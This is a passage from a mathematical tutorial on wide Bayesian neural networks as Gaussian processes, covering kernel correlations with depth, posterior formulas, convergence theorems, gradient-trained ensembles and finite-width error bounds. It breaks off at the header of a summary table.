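The critical value for tanh is σ_w² = 1. In both cases it is 1/φ′(0)², because the activation is approximately linear for small inputs. The logistic sigmoid has no such threshold because its output at zero is 1/2, so the variance in the next layer is at least σ_w²/4.

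### How correlations change with depth

Suppose the variances of two inputs have both reached V*, and let c be the correlation of their pre-activations. For an erf network without biases, the next layer has correlation

c′ = arcsin(sc)/arcsin(s), with s = 2V*/(1 + 2V*).

Perfect correlation (c = 1) is a fixed point of this map, since two identical inputs stay identical. What happens to inputs that are merely similar depends on the slope at c = 1, which for erf is

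χ = σ_w² E[φ′(Z)²] = (4σ_w²/π)/√(1 + 4V*).

This formula for χ also holds with biases. Each layer multiplies a small gap 1 − c by about χ, so similar inputs move apart if χ > 1 and closer together if χ < 1. Physicists call the network chaotic in the first case and ordered in the second. Helias and colleagues relate the boundary at χ = 1 to the transition to chaos in recurrent networks.

At σ_w² = 1 without biases, χ is 1.017, so the network is barely chaotic. The slope of the map at c = 0 is 0.992, so even small correlations shrink by less than 1% per layer. A correlation of 0.9 between two inputs takes about 150 layers to fall to 0.5, compared with 15 layers at σ_w² = 2 and 7 at σ_w² = 4.

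Biases have the opposite effect, because a shared random bias adds the same amount to the variance and to the covariance. Doshi and colleagues solved for the boundary χ = 1 exactly:

V* = (16σ_w⁴/π² − 1)/4

σ_b² = V* − (2σ_w²/π) arcsin( 2V*/(1 + 2V*) ).

At σ_w² = 1, this critical bias variance is only 0.003. The next table gives several settings for erf. The depth scale, 1/|ln χ|, is the number of layers over which a small gap 1 − c changes by a factor of e.

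| σ_w² | σ_b² | V* | χ | Depth scale in layers | Correlation of distinct inputs tends to |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0.142 | 1.017 | 60 | 0 |
| 1 | 0.003 | 0.155 | 1.000 | infinite | 1, slowly |
| 1 | 0.1 | 0.388 | 0.797 | 4.4 | 1 |
| 2 | 0 | 0.881 | 1.197 | 5.6 | 0 |
| 2 | 0.324 | 1.371 | 1.000 | infinite | 1, slowly |
| 4 | 0 | 2.51 | 1.532 | 2.3 | 0 |

Exactly opposite inputs are an exception in the rows without biases, where their correlation stays at −1. With σ_w² = 1, adding a modest bias variance of 0.1 changes the network from one in which correlations last for dozens of layers to one in which differences between inputs disappear within about ten. In a chaotic network with biases, the correlation tends to a value between 0 and 1.

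Correlations between inputs still change with depth on the critical line, even though the depth scale there is infinite. Two inputs that start uncorrelated reach a correlation of 0.5 after roughly 45 layers at σ_w² = 1, but after only 3 at σ_w² = 2. Smaller weight variances preserve correlations longer because they keep the pre-activations in the nearly linear part of erf. At σ_w² = π/4 without biases, the change in correlation per layer falls off as 1/ℓ², so the correlations depend on the inputs even at infinite depth. However, the later layers are then almost linear and change little about the kernel except its scale.

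These results come from taking the width to infinity first, but Doshi and colleagues also tested the critical lines on finite networks with 50 layers of 500 units. They estimated χ from derivatives of one layer's pre-activations with respect to the previous layer's, and found that the boundaries agreed closely with the formulas.

### The logistic sigmoid

Joudaki and Hofmann (2024), in *Emergence of Globally Attracting Fixed Points in Deep Neural Networks*, proved that in bias-free networks whose variance stays constant from layer to layer, any nonlinear activation makes all correlations strictly between −1 and 1 converge to a single value. That value is 0 if the activation has mean zero under the Gaussian distribution of its input, as every odd activation does. Otherwise it is positive, and it equals 1 when the slope of the correlation map at c = 1 is at most 1.

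The logistic sigmoid falls in the last group by a wide margin. At σ_w² = 1 without biases after the first layer, V* is about 0.265 and χ is only about 0.06. For the two perpendicular inputs from the earlier example, with σ_u² = σ_a² = 1/2, the correlations of the output are:

| Hidden layers | erf | logistic (erf substitution) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.466 | 0.922 |
| 2 | 0.450 | 0.995 |
| 3 | 0.441 | 0.9997 |
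| 4 | 0.433 | 0.99998 |

The identity logistic(z) = 1/2 + (1/2) tanh(z/2) explains the difference. In terms of z/2, a deep logistic network has the same kernel as a tanh network with weight variance σ_w²/16 and bias variance σ_b²/4 + σ_w²/16. The effective bias variance is therefore never smaller than the effective weight variance, which keeps the network far inside the ordered region. Without explicit biases, χ reaches 1 only when σ_w² is about 100. Using 2·logistic(z) − 1, which equals tanh(z/2), avoids the problem by removing the constant 1/2 that causes it.

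Joudaki and Hofmann also estimate the depth at which a computer can no longer distinguish two inputs, as ln(1/ε)/ln(1/χ) for numerical precision ε. For single precision they set ln(1/ε) to 88, which corresponds to the smallest number the format can represent. Near c = 1, however, the limit is the format's 24-bit precision, which gives 16.6. By this measure, the logistic kernel above becomes constant to single precision after about six hidden layers, and to double precision after about thirteen.

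### What happens to predictions

If the kernel has become a constant v for every pair of inputs, the posterior mean is the same at every input, however much data there is. It equals Σy_μ/(P + T/v), the average of the labels pulled slightly towards zero. Tsuchida, Pearce and colleagues (2020), in *Avoiding Kernel Fixed Points*, proved that if all correlations tend to 1 with depth, draws from both the prior and the posterior become constant functions, provided the noise variance is positive.

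At the other extreme, the kernel is v when the two inputs are identical and zero otherwise. The model can fit the training labels, but its prediction at any new input is still the prior, with mean zero and variance v. An erf network with σ_w² = 4 and no biases comes close to this after 30 layers, which reduce the correlation between two inputs from 0.9 to about 0.01. A bottleneck does not prevent either outcome. Agrawal and colleagues proved that, for sigmoidal activations, the joint distribution of the outputs at two inputs converges to the same limit with or without a bottleneck as the number of wide layers above it grows.

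At moderate depth, the eigenvalues of the kernel matrix show how serious the problem is. When fitting the labels, Gaussian process regression multiplies their component along an eigenvector with eigenvalue λ by λ/(λ + T). Suppose there are 100 perpendicular inputs of length 1, so that every pair is like the pair in the example, and T = 0.01. After three hidden layers, the logistic kernel has one eigenvalue of 26.5, which corresponds to the average of the labels, and 99 eigenvalues of 0.00007. The model therefore reproduces less than 1% of any variation around the average. With erf, the 99 smaller eigenvalues are 0.143, and the model reproduces 93% of the variation.

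Rescaling can fix the logistic kernel at this depth. Multiplying the readout variance by 1,000 raises the small eigenvalues to 0.07, well above the noise, but it also gives the function's overall level a prior standard deviation of about 16. In deeper networks, rounding errors eventually prevent this from working. Rescaling doesn't fix a nearly diagonal kernel, because almost no covariance between different inputs remains to be amplified.

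### A procedure for choosing the variances

1. **Set the first layer.** Centre and standardise the inputs, divide σ_u² by their number, and choose σ_u and σ_a for the length scales wanted. A first-layer variance V_1 of about 1 is a reasonable start.
2. **Set the hidden layers.** Choose σ_w² and compute σ_b² from the critical-line formula. For erf networks with only a few hidden layers, σ_w² = 2 and σ_b² = 0.32 give a strongly nonlinear kernel. With ten or more, values nearer σ_w² = 1 and σ_b² = 0.003 preserve more of the differences between inputs. For tanh, multiply both variances by 4/π. For a logistic network with more than two hidden layers, change the activation to tanh(z/2) if possible.
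3. **Follow a few pairs of inputs.** Run the recursion to the full depth for a close pair, a typical pair and a distant pair from the data. Their final correlations should still be clearly different from one another.
4. **Set the readout.** Choose the variance of the last layer's weights so that the prior variance of the output matches that of the labels. Without an output bias, this changes only the overall scale of the kernel.
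5. **Compute the eigenvalues.** Use the full training set, or a random subset of one or two thousand examples, and compare the eigenvalues with T. If only one is larger than T, the model can learn little more than an average. If nearly all are about equal, it cannot generalise. In that case, compute the eigenvalues of K_1 as well: if those are well spread, the later layers are to blame, and if not, the inputs themselves are nearly equidistant.
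6. **Refine the choice with the labels.** Adjust the variances to maximise the marginal likelihood, the probability of the training labels under the Gaussian process prior, and then repeat steps 3 and 5.

Matthews and colleagues used marginal likelihood to choose the variances for their larger data sets, because fixed variances often gave a prior so unsuitable that the comparison was uninformative. They fitted the noise variance, along with one weight variance and one bias variance shared by all layers, and used the fitted values in both the Gaussian process and the finite network. Any comparison of the two should use the same variances in both, since a difference would look like an error in the approximation.

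Layer normalisation makes the choice of prior variances less delicate. It rescales the pre-activations to variance 1 in every layer, so the critical condition for erf becomes a fixed ratio, σ_b ≈ 0.324σ_w, according to Doshi and colleagues. Without biases, χ is 1.23 for every weight variance. Normalisation also changes the kernel, so the recursion must include it.

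## From a Gaussian prior to the posterior prediction

Once the modeller has chosen the prior variances, prediction needs only the rule for conditioning one Gaussian vector on another. As before, K is the kernel matrix of the training inputs. Let k be the vector of kernel values between a new input x′ and each training input, and y the vector of targets. Under the prior, y and f(x′) are jointly Gaussian with mean zero. The covariance of y is K + T·I, because each target is an output plus independent noise, and the covariance of y with f(x′) is k. Given the data, f(x′) is therefore Gaussian with

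mean m(x′) = k·(K + T·I)^(-1) y

variance s²(x′) = K(x′, x′) − k·(K + T·I)^(-1) k.

A new noisy measurement at x′ has the same mean, but its variance is s²(x′) + T. *Deep Neural Networks as Gaussian Processes* (Lee, Bahri and colleagues, 2017) uses the same formulas for deep networks, since depth and activation enter only through the kernel.

The mean is a weighted sum of the targets. The variance depends on the training inputs but not on the targets. In a finite network, the variance can also depend on the targets, because surprising targets shift the posterior towards other values of the random kernel K_N.

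In practice, one factorises K + T·I once into a triangular matrix and its transpose (the Cholesky factorisation). After that, each mean takes about P operations and each variance about P². The same factorisation gives the log marginal likelihood:

log p(y) = −(1/2) y·(K + T·I)^(-1) y − (1/2) log det(K + T·I) − (P/2) log 2π.

### The two-input example with one target

Take the erf network from the earlier example, with K(x, x) = K(x′, x′) = 0.465 and K(x, x′) = 0.216. Suppose the only training example is x = (1, 0) with target y = 1, and the noise variance is T = 0.1. At x′ = (0, 1), the formulas give

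m(x′) = 0.216/(0.465 + 0.1) = 0.383

s²(x′) = 0.465 − 0.216²/(0.465 + 0.1) = 0.382.

The prior has mean 0 and variance 0.465, so one example at a perpendicular input moves the prediction more than a third of the way to the target but removes only 18% of the variance. A 95% interval for f(x′) runs from −0.83 to 1.59. At the training input itself, the posterior mean is 0.823 and the posterior variance is 0.082.

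A logistic network with the same prior variances gives a mean of 0.69 and a variance of 0.11 at x′. Its kernel contains the constant 1/4 from the random offset that both inputs share, and under the posterior, this offset accounts for most of the observed target.

### Convergence of the exact posterior

These formulas describe a network of infinite width. The central limit argument justifies them as an approximation to the prior of a wide network, and the posterior needs a further step. Hron, Bahri and colleagues (2020), in *Exact posterior distributions of wide Bayesian neural networks*, supplied it. They proved that the exact posterior over functions converges in distribution to the posterior of the limiting process under three conditions:

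- The prior over functions converges in distribution as the width grows.
- The targets depend on the weights only through the outputs at the training inputs, and the likelihood ℓ is a bounded, continuous function of those outputs that is the same at every width.
- The average of ℓ under the limiting prior is positive.

In the proof, E_N denotes the average over the prior of a network of width N, and h is any bounded, continuous function of the outputs at training and test inputs.

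1. By Bayes' rule, the posterior average of h is E_N[hℓ]/Z_N, where Z_N = E_N[ℓ] is the prior average of the likelihood.
2. Convergence in distribution means that the average of every bounded, continuous function converges. Since ℓ is such a function, Z_N converges to its value Z under the limiting prior.
3. The product hℓ is also bounded and continuous, so E_N[hℓ] converges too.
4. Because Z is positive, the ratio converges to the posterior average of h under the limiting process.

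These steps do not depend on the architecture. For erf, tanh and logistic networks of any fixed depth, the prior converges by the theorem of Matthews and colleagues, so the posterior converges too. Gaussian noise with a fixed variance T > 0 meets the condition on ℓ. Noise-free data do not, because the posterior then conditions on an exact match and has no bounded likelihood function. The condition also fails if T shrinks as the network widens.

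Convergence in distribution does not guarantee that means and variances converge. For example, a variable that equals N with probability 1/N and is otherwise zero converges to zero in distribution as N grows, but its mean is always 1. For unbounded functions h, Hron and colleagues therefore also require the prior average of |h| to be finite and to converge to its value under the limiting prior, which ensures that the posterior average of h converges. The predictive mean uses h = f(x′), and the variance also uses h = f(x′)².

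Saturating activations satisfy this extra condition. With one hidden layer, the prior variance of f(x′) equals K(x′, x′) at every width. With more layers, it is σ_b² + σ_w² E_N[φ(z)²], where z is a pre-activation in the last hidden layer. Since φ² is bounded and continuous and z converges in distribution, this variance converges, and so does the average of |f(x′)|.

### A fixed data set and a growing network

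The theorem fixes the data set first and then lets N go to infinity. For each data set there is some width beyond which the approximation is good, but the proof does not show how large that width is or how it depends on P. *Entropic bounds for conditionally Gaussian vectors and applications to neural networks* (Celli and Peccati, 2025) later proved an error bound of order 1/N for fixed data.

Computing the posterior involves dividing by Z_N, so any discrepancy between the finite network's prior and the Gaussian process is multiplied by roughly 1/Z. With the Gaussian likelihood scaled to a maximum of 1, Z is 0.17 in the example with one target. Z tends to fall exponentially as examples accumulate, so a discrepancy that is harmless with three examples may be serious with three hundred. If P grows with N, the likelihood is a different function at each width and the theorem does not apply. The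 theorem also does not cover the limit in *Beyond NNGP*, where the outputs shrink as the width grows and the posterior selects kernels that are highly improbable under the prior.

### Classification

With a Gaussian prior, the limiting posterior is Gaussian only if the likelihood ℓ is also Gaussian. At the training inputs, the posterior density is proportional to the prior density times ℓ. The log prior density is quadratic in the outputs, so the log posterior density is quadratic only if log ℓ is too.

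For classification into C classes, the network usually has C outputs, which the softmax function converts into probabilities by exponentiating each one and dividing by the total. The likelihood is the product of the probabilities that the network assigns to the correct labels. It is continuous and never exceeds 1, so the convergence theorem still holds. But the limit is a Gaussian process reweighted by the softmax likelihood, and its averages have no closed form. *Wide Neural Networks of Any Depth Evolve as Linear Models* (Lee, Xiao and colleagues, 2019) notes that this case requires either sampling or variational methods, the latter of which fit a simpler distribution to the posterior. The calculation is still easier than for the network, because its unknowns are the P × C outputs at the training inputs rather than all the weights.

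A softmax likelihood also makes the outputs for different classes dependent in the posterior. They are independent under the NNGP prior, and they stay independent under a Gaussian likelihood if the noise is independent across outputs. But each softmax probability depends on all C outputs, so conditioning on the labels introduces correlations between them.

With two classes, a single output and the logistic function suffice. Suppose the example has the class label 1 at x instead of the target y = 1. The probability of class 1 at x′ is then E[logistic(f(x)) logistic(f(x′))]/E[logistic(f(x))]. The denominator is 1/2 by symmetry. The numerator has the same form as the kernel of a logistic network, so the erf substitution applies, with V = V′ = 0.465 and C = 0.216. The label raises the probability of class 1 from 0.50 to 0.52 at x′, and only to 0.55 at x itself. A class label is much weaker evidence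 than a real-valued target with little noise, and under this prior the outputs are too small to produce confident probabilities. A larger σ_v² would allow more confident predictions.

Many experiments avoid the difficulty by treating classification as regression on numerical class labels. Lee, Bahri and colleagues did this for the MNIST handwritten digits and for CIFAR-10. They describe the method as less principled but effective, and it gave them exact Gaussian process predictions to compare with those of trained networks. The outputs are not probabilities, and their variances still do not depend on the labels.

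### Why individual weights return to their prior

Hron, Bahri and colleagues also proved that, as the network widens, the posterior of any fixed, finite set of weights converges to the prior of those weights, even though the posterior over functions differs from its prior. The output bias is the only parameter whose posterior does not converge to its prior.

The example shows how both can be true. Hold the hidden units' weights fixed, so that the network is a linear regression on its N hidden activations, and write φ_i(x) for the activation of unit i. Given the target y at x, the readout weight v_i, which has prior variance 1, has posterior mean

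N^(-1/2) φ_i(x) y / (K_N(x, x) + T).

With 1,000 units and y = 1, this is at most 0.056, since |φ_i(x)| never exceeds 1 and K_N(x, x) is close to 0.465. The variance of v_i falls by less than 0.2%. Nobody could tell from a single weight that the network had seen any data. But the small shifts are coordinated, because each one is proportional to φ_i(x). Their combined effect on the output at x′ is

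(1/N) Σ φ_i(x) φ_i(x′) / (K_N(x, x) + T) ≈ 0.216/0.565 = 0.383,

which is the mean that the Gaussian process formula gave. As N grows, each shift shrinks like N^(-1/2), while their sum, which carries another factor of N^(-1/2), stays the same.

The posterior over the whole weight vector therefore does not converge to the prior. In the example, the vector of shifts in the readout weights has a length of about 1.2 prior standard deviations at any large width. In a similar linear model, Hron, Bahri and colleagues found that the posterior's Kullback–Leibler divergence from the prior, a measure of how much the two distributions differ, does not vanish as the number of weights grows. They caution that the result for individual weights reveals little about finite networks. *Wide Bayesian neural networks have a simple weight posterior* (Hron, Novak and colleagues, 2022) gives a data-dependent change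 of variables that absorbs the coordinated shift. In the new variables, the divergence does vanish as width grows, which also makes the posterior easier to sample.

The output bias is an exception because its contribution to the output is not divided among many parameters. If σ_b² were 0.1 in the example, conditioning on the target would move the mean of b from 0 to 0.15 at any network width.

The information lies in the dependence between weights, so approximations that ignore this dependence can lose all of it. Mean-field variational inference approximates the posterior by a distribution in which all weights are independent. Coker, Bruinsma and colleagues (2022) proved in *Wide Mean-Field Bayesian Neural Networks Ignore the Data* that for odd activations and Gaussian noise, the best such approximation fails to model the data when the network is wide. The formula for the posterior mean of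 v_i suggests why. The shift in v_i must have the same sign as φ_i(x), which depends on the unit's input weights. If v_i is independent of those weights and they stay near their prior, an odd activation averages to zero and the shifts cancel. The convergence theorem concerns the exact posterior, so a very wide erf network fitted by mean-field variational inference can still be far from the NNGP posterior.

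### Rejection sampling with erf networks

Hron, Bahri and colleagues tested their theorem on networks with three hidden layers of erf units, a single real-valued input and noise variance 0.01. They used rejection sampling, which is slow but exact:

1. Draw all the weights from the prior.
2. Compute exp(−Σ (y_μ − f(x_μ))² / 2T), which lies between 0 and 1.
3. Keep the network with that probability and otherwise discard it.

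The networks that remain are independent draws from the exact posterior, so the comparison does not depend on whether a Markov chain has converged. The experimenters drew two million networks at each of four widths:

| Width | Networks kept | Share of proposals |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3,187 | 0.16% |
| 10 | 6,796 | 0.34% |
| 100 | 8,348 | 0.42% |
| 1,000 | 8,596 | 0.43% |

At 100 equally spaced inputs between −π and π, the networks' posterior mean and covariance converged towards those of the NNGP as the width grew. In plots, the widest networks' predictions were indistinguishable from the NNGP's.

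The acceptance counts are a separate check, because the share of networks kept estimates Z_N, the normalising constant in the proof. This share more than doubles between widths 1 and 100 but rises by only 3% between 100 and 1,000. Random variation in the counts at widths 100 and 1,000 is about 1% each, so Z_N has nearly stopped changing by width 100.

This is strong evidence, but the problem is small. Z_N collapses as data accumulate, so rejection sampling cannot handle much larger data sets, which require MCMC.

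### An earlier comparison on six data sets

Matthews and colleagues had already compared posteriors using a Markov chain method that combines Hamiltonian Monte Carlo with elliptical slice sampling. Their networks had three hidden layers of only 50 units, with ReLU activations, so the results apply to erf networks only by analogy. They used the fitted prior variances described earlier only for the three data sets with 100 examples.

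| Data set | Training examples | Inputs | Agreement with the Gaussian process |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small regression | 3 | 1 | very close |
| Small XOR | 4 | 2 | very close |
| Random network | 10 | 4 | close, with a slightly narrower distribution for the network |
| Snelson | 100 | 1 | very close |
| Smooth XOR | 100 | 2 | close |
| Yacht | 100 | 6 | poor |

The XOR data sets are versions of the "exclusive or" function, Snelson is a standard benchmark curve, and the yacht data relate a hull's resistance to six design attributes. On small XOR, the two posterior means differed by 0.064 on average over a grid of inputs, and the log marginal likelihoods agreed to within 1. On the yacht data, the finite network predicted the 208 test examples significantly better than the Gaussian process did.

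Two of the good matches are surprising, because 100 examples and 50 units per layer give a ratio P/N of 2. Both data sets have only one or two inputs. They probably match well because a smooth kernel on such data has few eigenvalues larger than the noise, so 100 examples constrain the function in far fewer than 100 independent ways. The yacht data have the most inputs of the six sets, as Matthews and colleagues point out. Low noise alone is a less likely cause of the yacht mismatch, since the smooth XOR data also had added noise of variance 0.01. But one failure among six data sets is not enough to separate the effect of dimension from that of the particular function.

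For the Snelson data, the two million samples from the network took 44 hours on ten processor cores, while the Gaussian process took seconds.

### Gradient training leads to a different Gaussian process

Many people train an ensemble of networks by gradient descent from random initial weights and use the spread of their predictions to measure uncertainty. At infinite width, these predictions also follow a Gaussian process, but generally not the NNGP posterior. The noisy Langevin dynamics described earlier does sample the posterior, because its noise and prior term keep acting on the weights until they reach equilibrium. Plain gradient descent on the squared error has no noise or prior term, and its only randomness comes from the initial weights.

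Lee, Xiao and colleagues showed that a sufficiently wide network stays so close to its initial weights during training that it behaves like a linear function of them. Its evolution depends on the neural tangent kernel (NTK), written Θ, which is the inner product of the gradients of the output at two inputs. If each parameter is measured in units of its prior standard deviation, the NTK of a network with one hidden layer is

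Θ(x, x′) = K(x, x′) + σ_v² C E[φ′(Z)φ′(Z′)],

where, for erf,

E[φ′(Z)φ′(Z′)] = (4/π) / √((1 + 2V)(1 + 2V′) − 4C²).

The term K comes from training the readout weights and output bias, and the remainder comes from training the hidden layer. If f_0 is the random function before training, the network that fits all the targets exactly is

f(x′) = f_0(x′) + θ·Θ^(-1) (y − f_0(X)),

where θ is the vector of NTK values between x′ and the training inputs, Θ is the matrix for the training inputs and f_0(X) is the vector of initial outputs. The trained function is Gaussian because f_0 is, but it involves two kernels: K determines the random start, and Θ determines how training corrects it. Unless the two are proportional, the result is not the posterior of any probabilistic model.

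In the two-input example, Θ(x, x) = 1.034 and Θ(x, x′) = 0.441. Predictions at x′ from the single target y = 1 are then:

| Method | Mean | Variance |
|---|---|---|
| NNGP posterior, T = 0.1 | 0.383 | 0.382 |
| NNGP posterior as T → 0 | 0.466 | 0.364 |
| Gradient descent on all layers, exact fit | 0.427 | 0.365 |
| Gaussian process posterior with Θ as the prior kernel, T → 0 | 0.427 | 0.846 |

The noise-free NNGP posterior is the right comparison for gradient descent, since both fit the target exactly. Their means differ by 0.039, and their variances are nearly equal. The variance after gradient training is never smaller than the NNGP posterior variance, because each is the variance of the difference between f_0(x′) and a weighted sum of the initial training outputs, and the NNGP posterior uses the weights that minimize this variance.

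Mosig García, Agazzi and Trevisan (2025), in *Quantitative convergence of trained single layer neural networks to Gaussian processes*, proved a bound on how quickly trained networks approach the two-kernel process. For one hidden layer of width N, the squared Wasserstein distance at any single test input (the mean squared gap when the two distributions are paired as closely as possible) is at most of order (log N)/N. The activation and its derivative must be bounded and Lipschitz continuous, as they are for the logistic sigmoid, tanh and erf. The bound holds when the training time is fixed or grows like a power of N, but it is not uniform over all training times. At each of several widths from 2 to 256, they also trained 10,000 sigmoid networks on one example, and the distance fell as the width increased. Widening the networks in a trained ensemble therefore brings the ensemble closer to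 the two-kernel process, but does not remove any difference between that process and the NNGP posterior.

Similar accuracy can hide this difference. Lee, Bahri and colleagues found that the accuracy of trained networks approached that of the NNGP as the networks widened, but two models can classify equally well and still differ in their uncertainty. Hron, Bahri and colleagues plotted full predictive distributions in the rejection-sampling experiment, and found that the wide networks' posterior matched the NNGP and clearly differed from the NTK-based process.

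Gradient descent can produce samples from the NNGP posterior if it trains only the readout layer. The hidden layers then keep their random initial weights, the tangent kernel reduces to K, and in the infinite-width limit each trained network is a sample from the noise-free posterior. To include noise of variance T, one adds fresh noise to each network's targets and penalises the readout weights' distance from their initial values.

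*Bayesian Deep Ensembles via the Neural Tangent Kernel* (He, Lakshminarayanan and Teh, 2020) restores a Bayesian interpretation while training every layer. The initial function has covariance K, which lacks the variance that the hidden layers contribute to Θ, so the method adds a random, untrainable function with the missing covariance Θ − K to each network. In the infinite-width limit, the trained networks are samples from the posterior of a Gaussian process with prior kernel Θ (the last row of the table). This is a different prior from the Bayesian neural network's. He et al. proved that the resulting predictions are more conservative than those of a standard ensemble, and in the example their variance is more than twice as large.

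## Estimating the error at finite width with few data

The convergence theorem for the posterior does not give the width needed for an accurate approximation. When the data set is small, an estimate of the error can start from the prior. For one hidden layer with standard scaling, in which the readout weights have variance of order 1/N, the outputs of a finite network have exactly the same mean and covariance as the Gaussian process. Their distribution is also symmetric about zero, so all odd moments vanish and the first moment that can differ is the fourth.

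### The fourth moment at one input

The fourth moment follows from the random kernel K_N of the finite network.

1. Hold the input weights and hidden biases fixed. The output f(x) is then Gaussian with mean zero and variance K_N(x, x), so its fourth moment is 3K_N².
2. Average over the hidden units. Since K_N has mean K, E[f(x)⁴] = 3K² + 3Var(K_N).
3. The Gaussian process has fourth moment 3K², so the excess is 3Var(K_N). K_N contains an average of N independent terms σ_v²φ², so its variance is σ_v⁴Var(φ²)/N.
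4. Divide by K². Without an output bias, the excess kurtosis is 3Var(φ²)/(N E[φ²]²).

For erf with pre-activation variance V = 1, E[φ²] = 0.465 and E[φ⁴] = 0.337, which gives 1.7/N. For a linear unit the two moments are 1 and 3, which gives 6/N, and for ReLU they are 1/2 and 3/2, which gives 15/N.

| Activation | Pre-activation variance V | N × excess kurtosis |
|---|---|---|
| erf | 0.25 | 3.3 |
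| erf | 1 | 1.7 |
| erf | 4 | 0.8 |
| tanh | 1 | 1.9 |
| logistic | 1 | 1.6 |
| linear | any | 6 |
| ReLU | any | 15 |
| sign | any | 0 |

Saturation makes the output more Gaussian because φ² barely varies when a unit is nearly always close to ±1. The logistic figure is misleadingly low because it includes the constant offset, which is exactly Gaussian. The part of the output that varies with x has an excess kurtosis of 3.4/N.

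The finite-width corrections are small at ordinary widths. *Bayesian inference with finitely wide neural networks* (Lu, 2023) gives the finite-width density at one input as the Gaussian density multiplied by 1 + (κ/24)(z⁴ − 6z² + 3), where κ is the excess kurtosis and z is the output in standard deviations. For 100 erf units at V = 1, this factor raises the probability of an output beyond two standard deviations by 0.3%, beyond three by 4% and beyond four by 15%. The total variation distance from the Gaussian, the largest difference between the probabilities that the two distributions give to the same event, is about 0.1/N at width N, or 0.001 for these 100 units.

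The first-order density is accurate even for narrow networks. Yaida (2019), in *Non-Gaussian processes and neural networks at finite widths*, drew a million networks with hidden layers of n and 2n units and recorded their outputs for one handwritten digit. The predicted density matched the histogram down to n of about 10 for linear units and about 30 for ReLU, where the excess kurtosis is about 0.9 and 0.75 respectively. If the same kurtosis threshold holds for erf, the formula is accurate for a single output with only two or three hidden units.

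### Why several inputs must be checked together

The distribution of the output at one input can be a poor guide to the distribution of the whole function. With sign activations and no output bias, the output at any one input is exactly Gaussian at every width, because multiplying a zero-mean Gaussian output weight v_i by ±1 leaves its distribution unchanged. But with one hidden unit, the outputs at two inputs always have the same absolute value, |v_1|, so they are jointly Gaussian only if they are always equal or always opposite.

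With more units, the discrepancy is small for any pair of inputs but accumulates over many. Suppose there are P perpendicular inputs, no biases and σ_v = 1, so that K is the identity matrix. Under the Gaussian process, the sum of the squared outputs has variance 2P. In the sign network its variance is

2P (1 + (P − 1)/N).

With P = N = 1,000 the variance is almost twice as large, although each output on its own is exactly Gaussian. The total variation distance between the joint distributions is about 0.23/N for two inputs and, when P/N is small, about 0.24P/N for many inputs. The distance therefore depends on the ratio of inputs to hidden units even before conditioning on data.

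The kurtosis formula also works for any linear combination of outputs, Σ c_k f(x_k), if the same combination of activations replaces φ. It can reveal errors that single outputs hide. For an erf network with one input, the slope at x = 0 has excess kurtosis

(3/N) (3(1 + 4σ_a²)/√(1 + 8σ_a²) − 1).

This is 12/N for σ_a = 1 and 24/N for σ_a = 2, while for the outputs at the same point it is 1.7/N and 0.8/N. Only a few units change near any given point, so the slope is effectively a sum of fewer terms. This may be part of why Williams, who used σ_a = 2, needed so many units.

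### Theorems that bound the distance

Quantitative central limit theorems turn such estimates into guarantees. Basteri and Trevisan proved one for any depth, and Wiederhold and colleagues give its constant explicitly for one hidden layer. It bounds the root-mean-square Wasserstein distance, W_2:

W_2 ≤ C/√N, with C² = E‖σ_v² φφᵀ − K‖² / λ.

Here φ is the vector of one unit's activations at the n inputs, K is the kernel matrix without the output bias, ‖·‖² is the sum of squared entries, and λ is the smallest non-zero eigenvalue of K.

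For a single input with V = 1, C is 0.51 for erf. At N = 1,000 the bound is 0.016, while the density formula above gives a true distance of about 0.12/N, or 0.00012. Closely spaced inputs make the bound much worse. With σ_u = σ_a = 1, adding the input 0.1 to the input 0 raises C from 0.51 to about 13. The two outputs have a correlation of 0.994, so the second adds little new information but makes λ very small.

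The number of inputs therefore matters mainly through λ. In their October 2026 paper, Wiederhold and colleagues obtain a total error of order √(n/N) for polynomial activations by assuming that λ grows in proportion to n. The assumption fails for erf, tanh and logistic units. Celli's *Wide neural networks with general weights* (2026) reports earlier work showing that the kernel matrix is invertible at any distinct inputs when the network has biases and its activation is continuous, differentiable almost everywhere and not a polynomial. The rank of the matrix then grows with n, so λ cannot grow in proportion to n. For S-shaped activations, nobody has shown that growth like √n is enough.

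The rate 1/√N is also slower than the truth when K is invertible. Favaro and colleagues proved upper and lower bounds of order 1/N for a single input. Celli and Peccati obtained 1/N for any fixed set of inputs, both in W_2 and in total variation. Their general bound for a mixture of Gaussians has the form

C_3 ‖E[K_N] − K‖ + C_4 (E‖K_N − K‖⁸)^(1/4).

The first term is zero for one hidden layer. In the second, K_N − K is of order N^(-1/2), so its eighth power is of order N^(-4), and the fourth root of that is of order 1/N. When a random kernel is too large as often as it is too small, the resulting errors largely cancel on average. The slower bound does not capture this cancellation because it bounds the gap between K_N and K before averaging. The constants depend on K, so nearly singular kernel matrices remain a problem.

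Celli's theorem, from January 2026, allows non-Gaussian weights with enough finite moments and makes the dependence on depth explicit. It uses the convex distance, which is like total variation but taken only over convex sets of outputs. The activation must be Lipschitz continuous, meaning that its slope is bounded. For several inputs and more than one hidden layer, its average slope must also be nonzero. Erf, tanh and the logistic sigmoid satisfy both conditions because their slopes are bounded and always positive.

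This generality makes the constants in the bound very large. For one hidden layer and one input, the numerical factors multiply to more than 10²³, before any factor that depends on the prior, the activation or the input. For several inputs, the bound contains the factor n^(n+6), where n is the number of inputs, and this factor is 10¹⁶ for ten inputs. The theorem is useful as a statement about rates. It shows, for example, that the Gaussian limit still holds when the depth L grows with the width N, if L stays below the cube root of (1/2) log₂ N, which is about two layers for a width of one million.

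For bounded activations and a single input, Celli proves a better rate,

√( Σ r^(L−ℓ)/N_ℓ ), with r = 6σ_w²/(πσ_b²) and ℓ running from 1 to L.

With the earlier suggestion for shallow erf networks, σ_w² = 2 and σ_b² = 0.324, r is about 12. This expression is then about 12 times as large for three equal hidden layers as for one. With σ_w² = 1 and σ_b² = 0.003, r is over 600.

All these bounds apply to a finite list of inputs. A functional bound covers a whole region, so adding inputs in that region cannot weaken it. Wiederhold and colleagues prove one at rate 1/√N for the largest gap in a compact region, but only for one hidden layer with a polynomial activation. For other activations, their method would give a slower rate that worsens with the input dimension. In *Non-asymptotic approximations of neural networks by Gaussian processes*, Eldan, Mikulincer and Schramm (2021) give a functional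 bound for tanh, averaged over the unit sphere, in a network without biases and with readout weights of ±1. This bound goes to zero more slowly than any power of the width. They point out that polynomial networks can compute only functions in a finite-dimensional space, whereas wide networks with other activations can approximate any square-integrable function on the sphere.

| Result | Distance | Rate | Hidden layers | Dependence on the number of inputs | Erf and logistic |
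|---|---|---|---|---|---|
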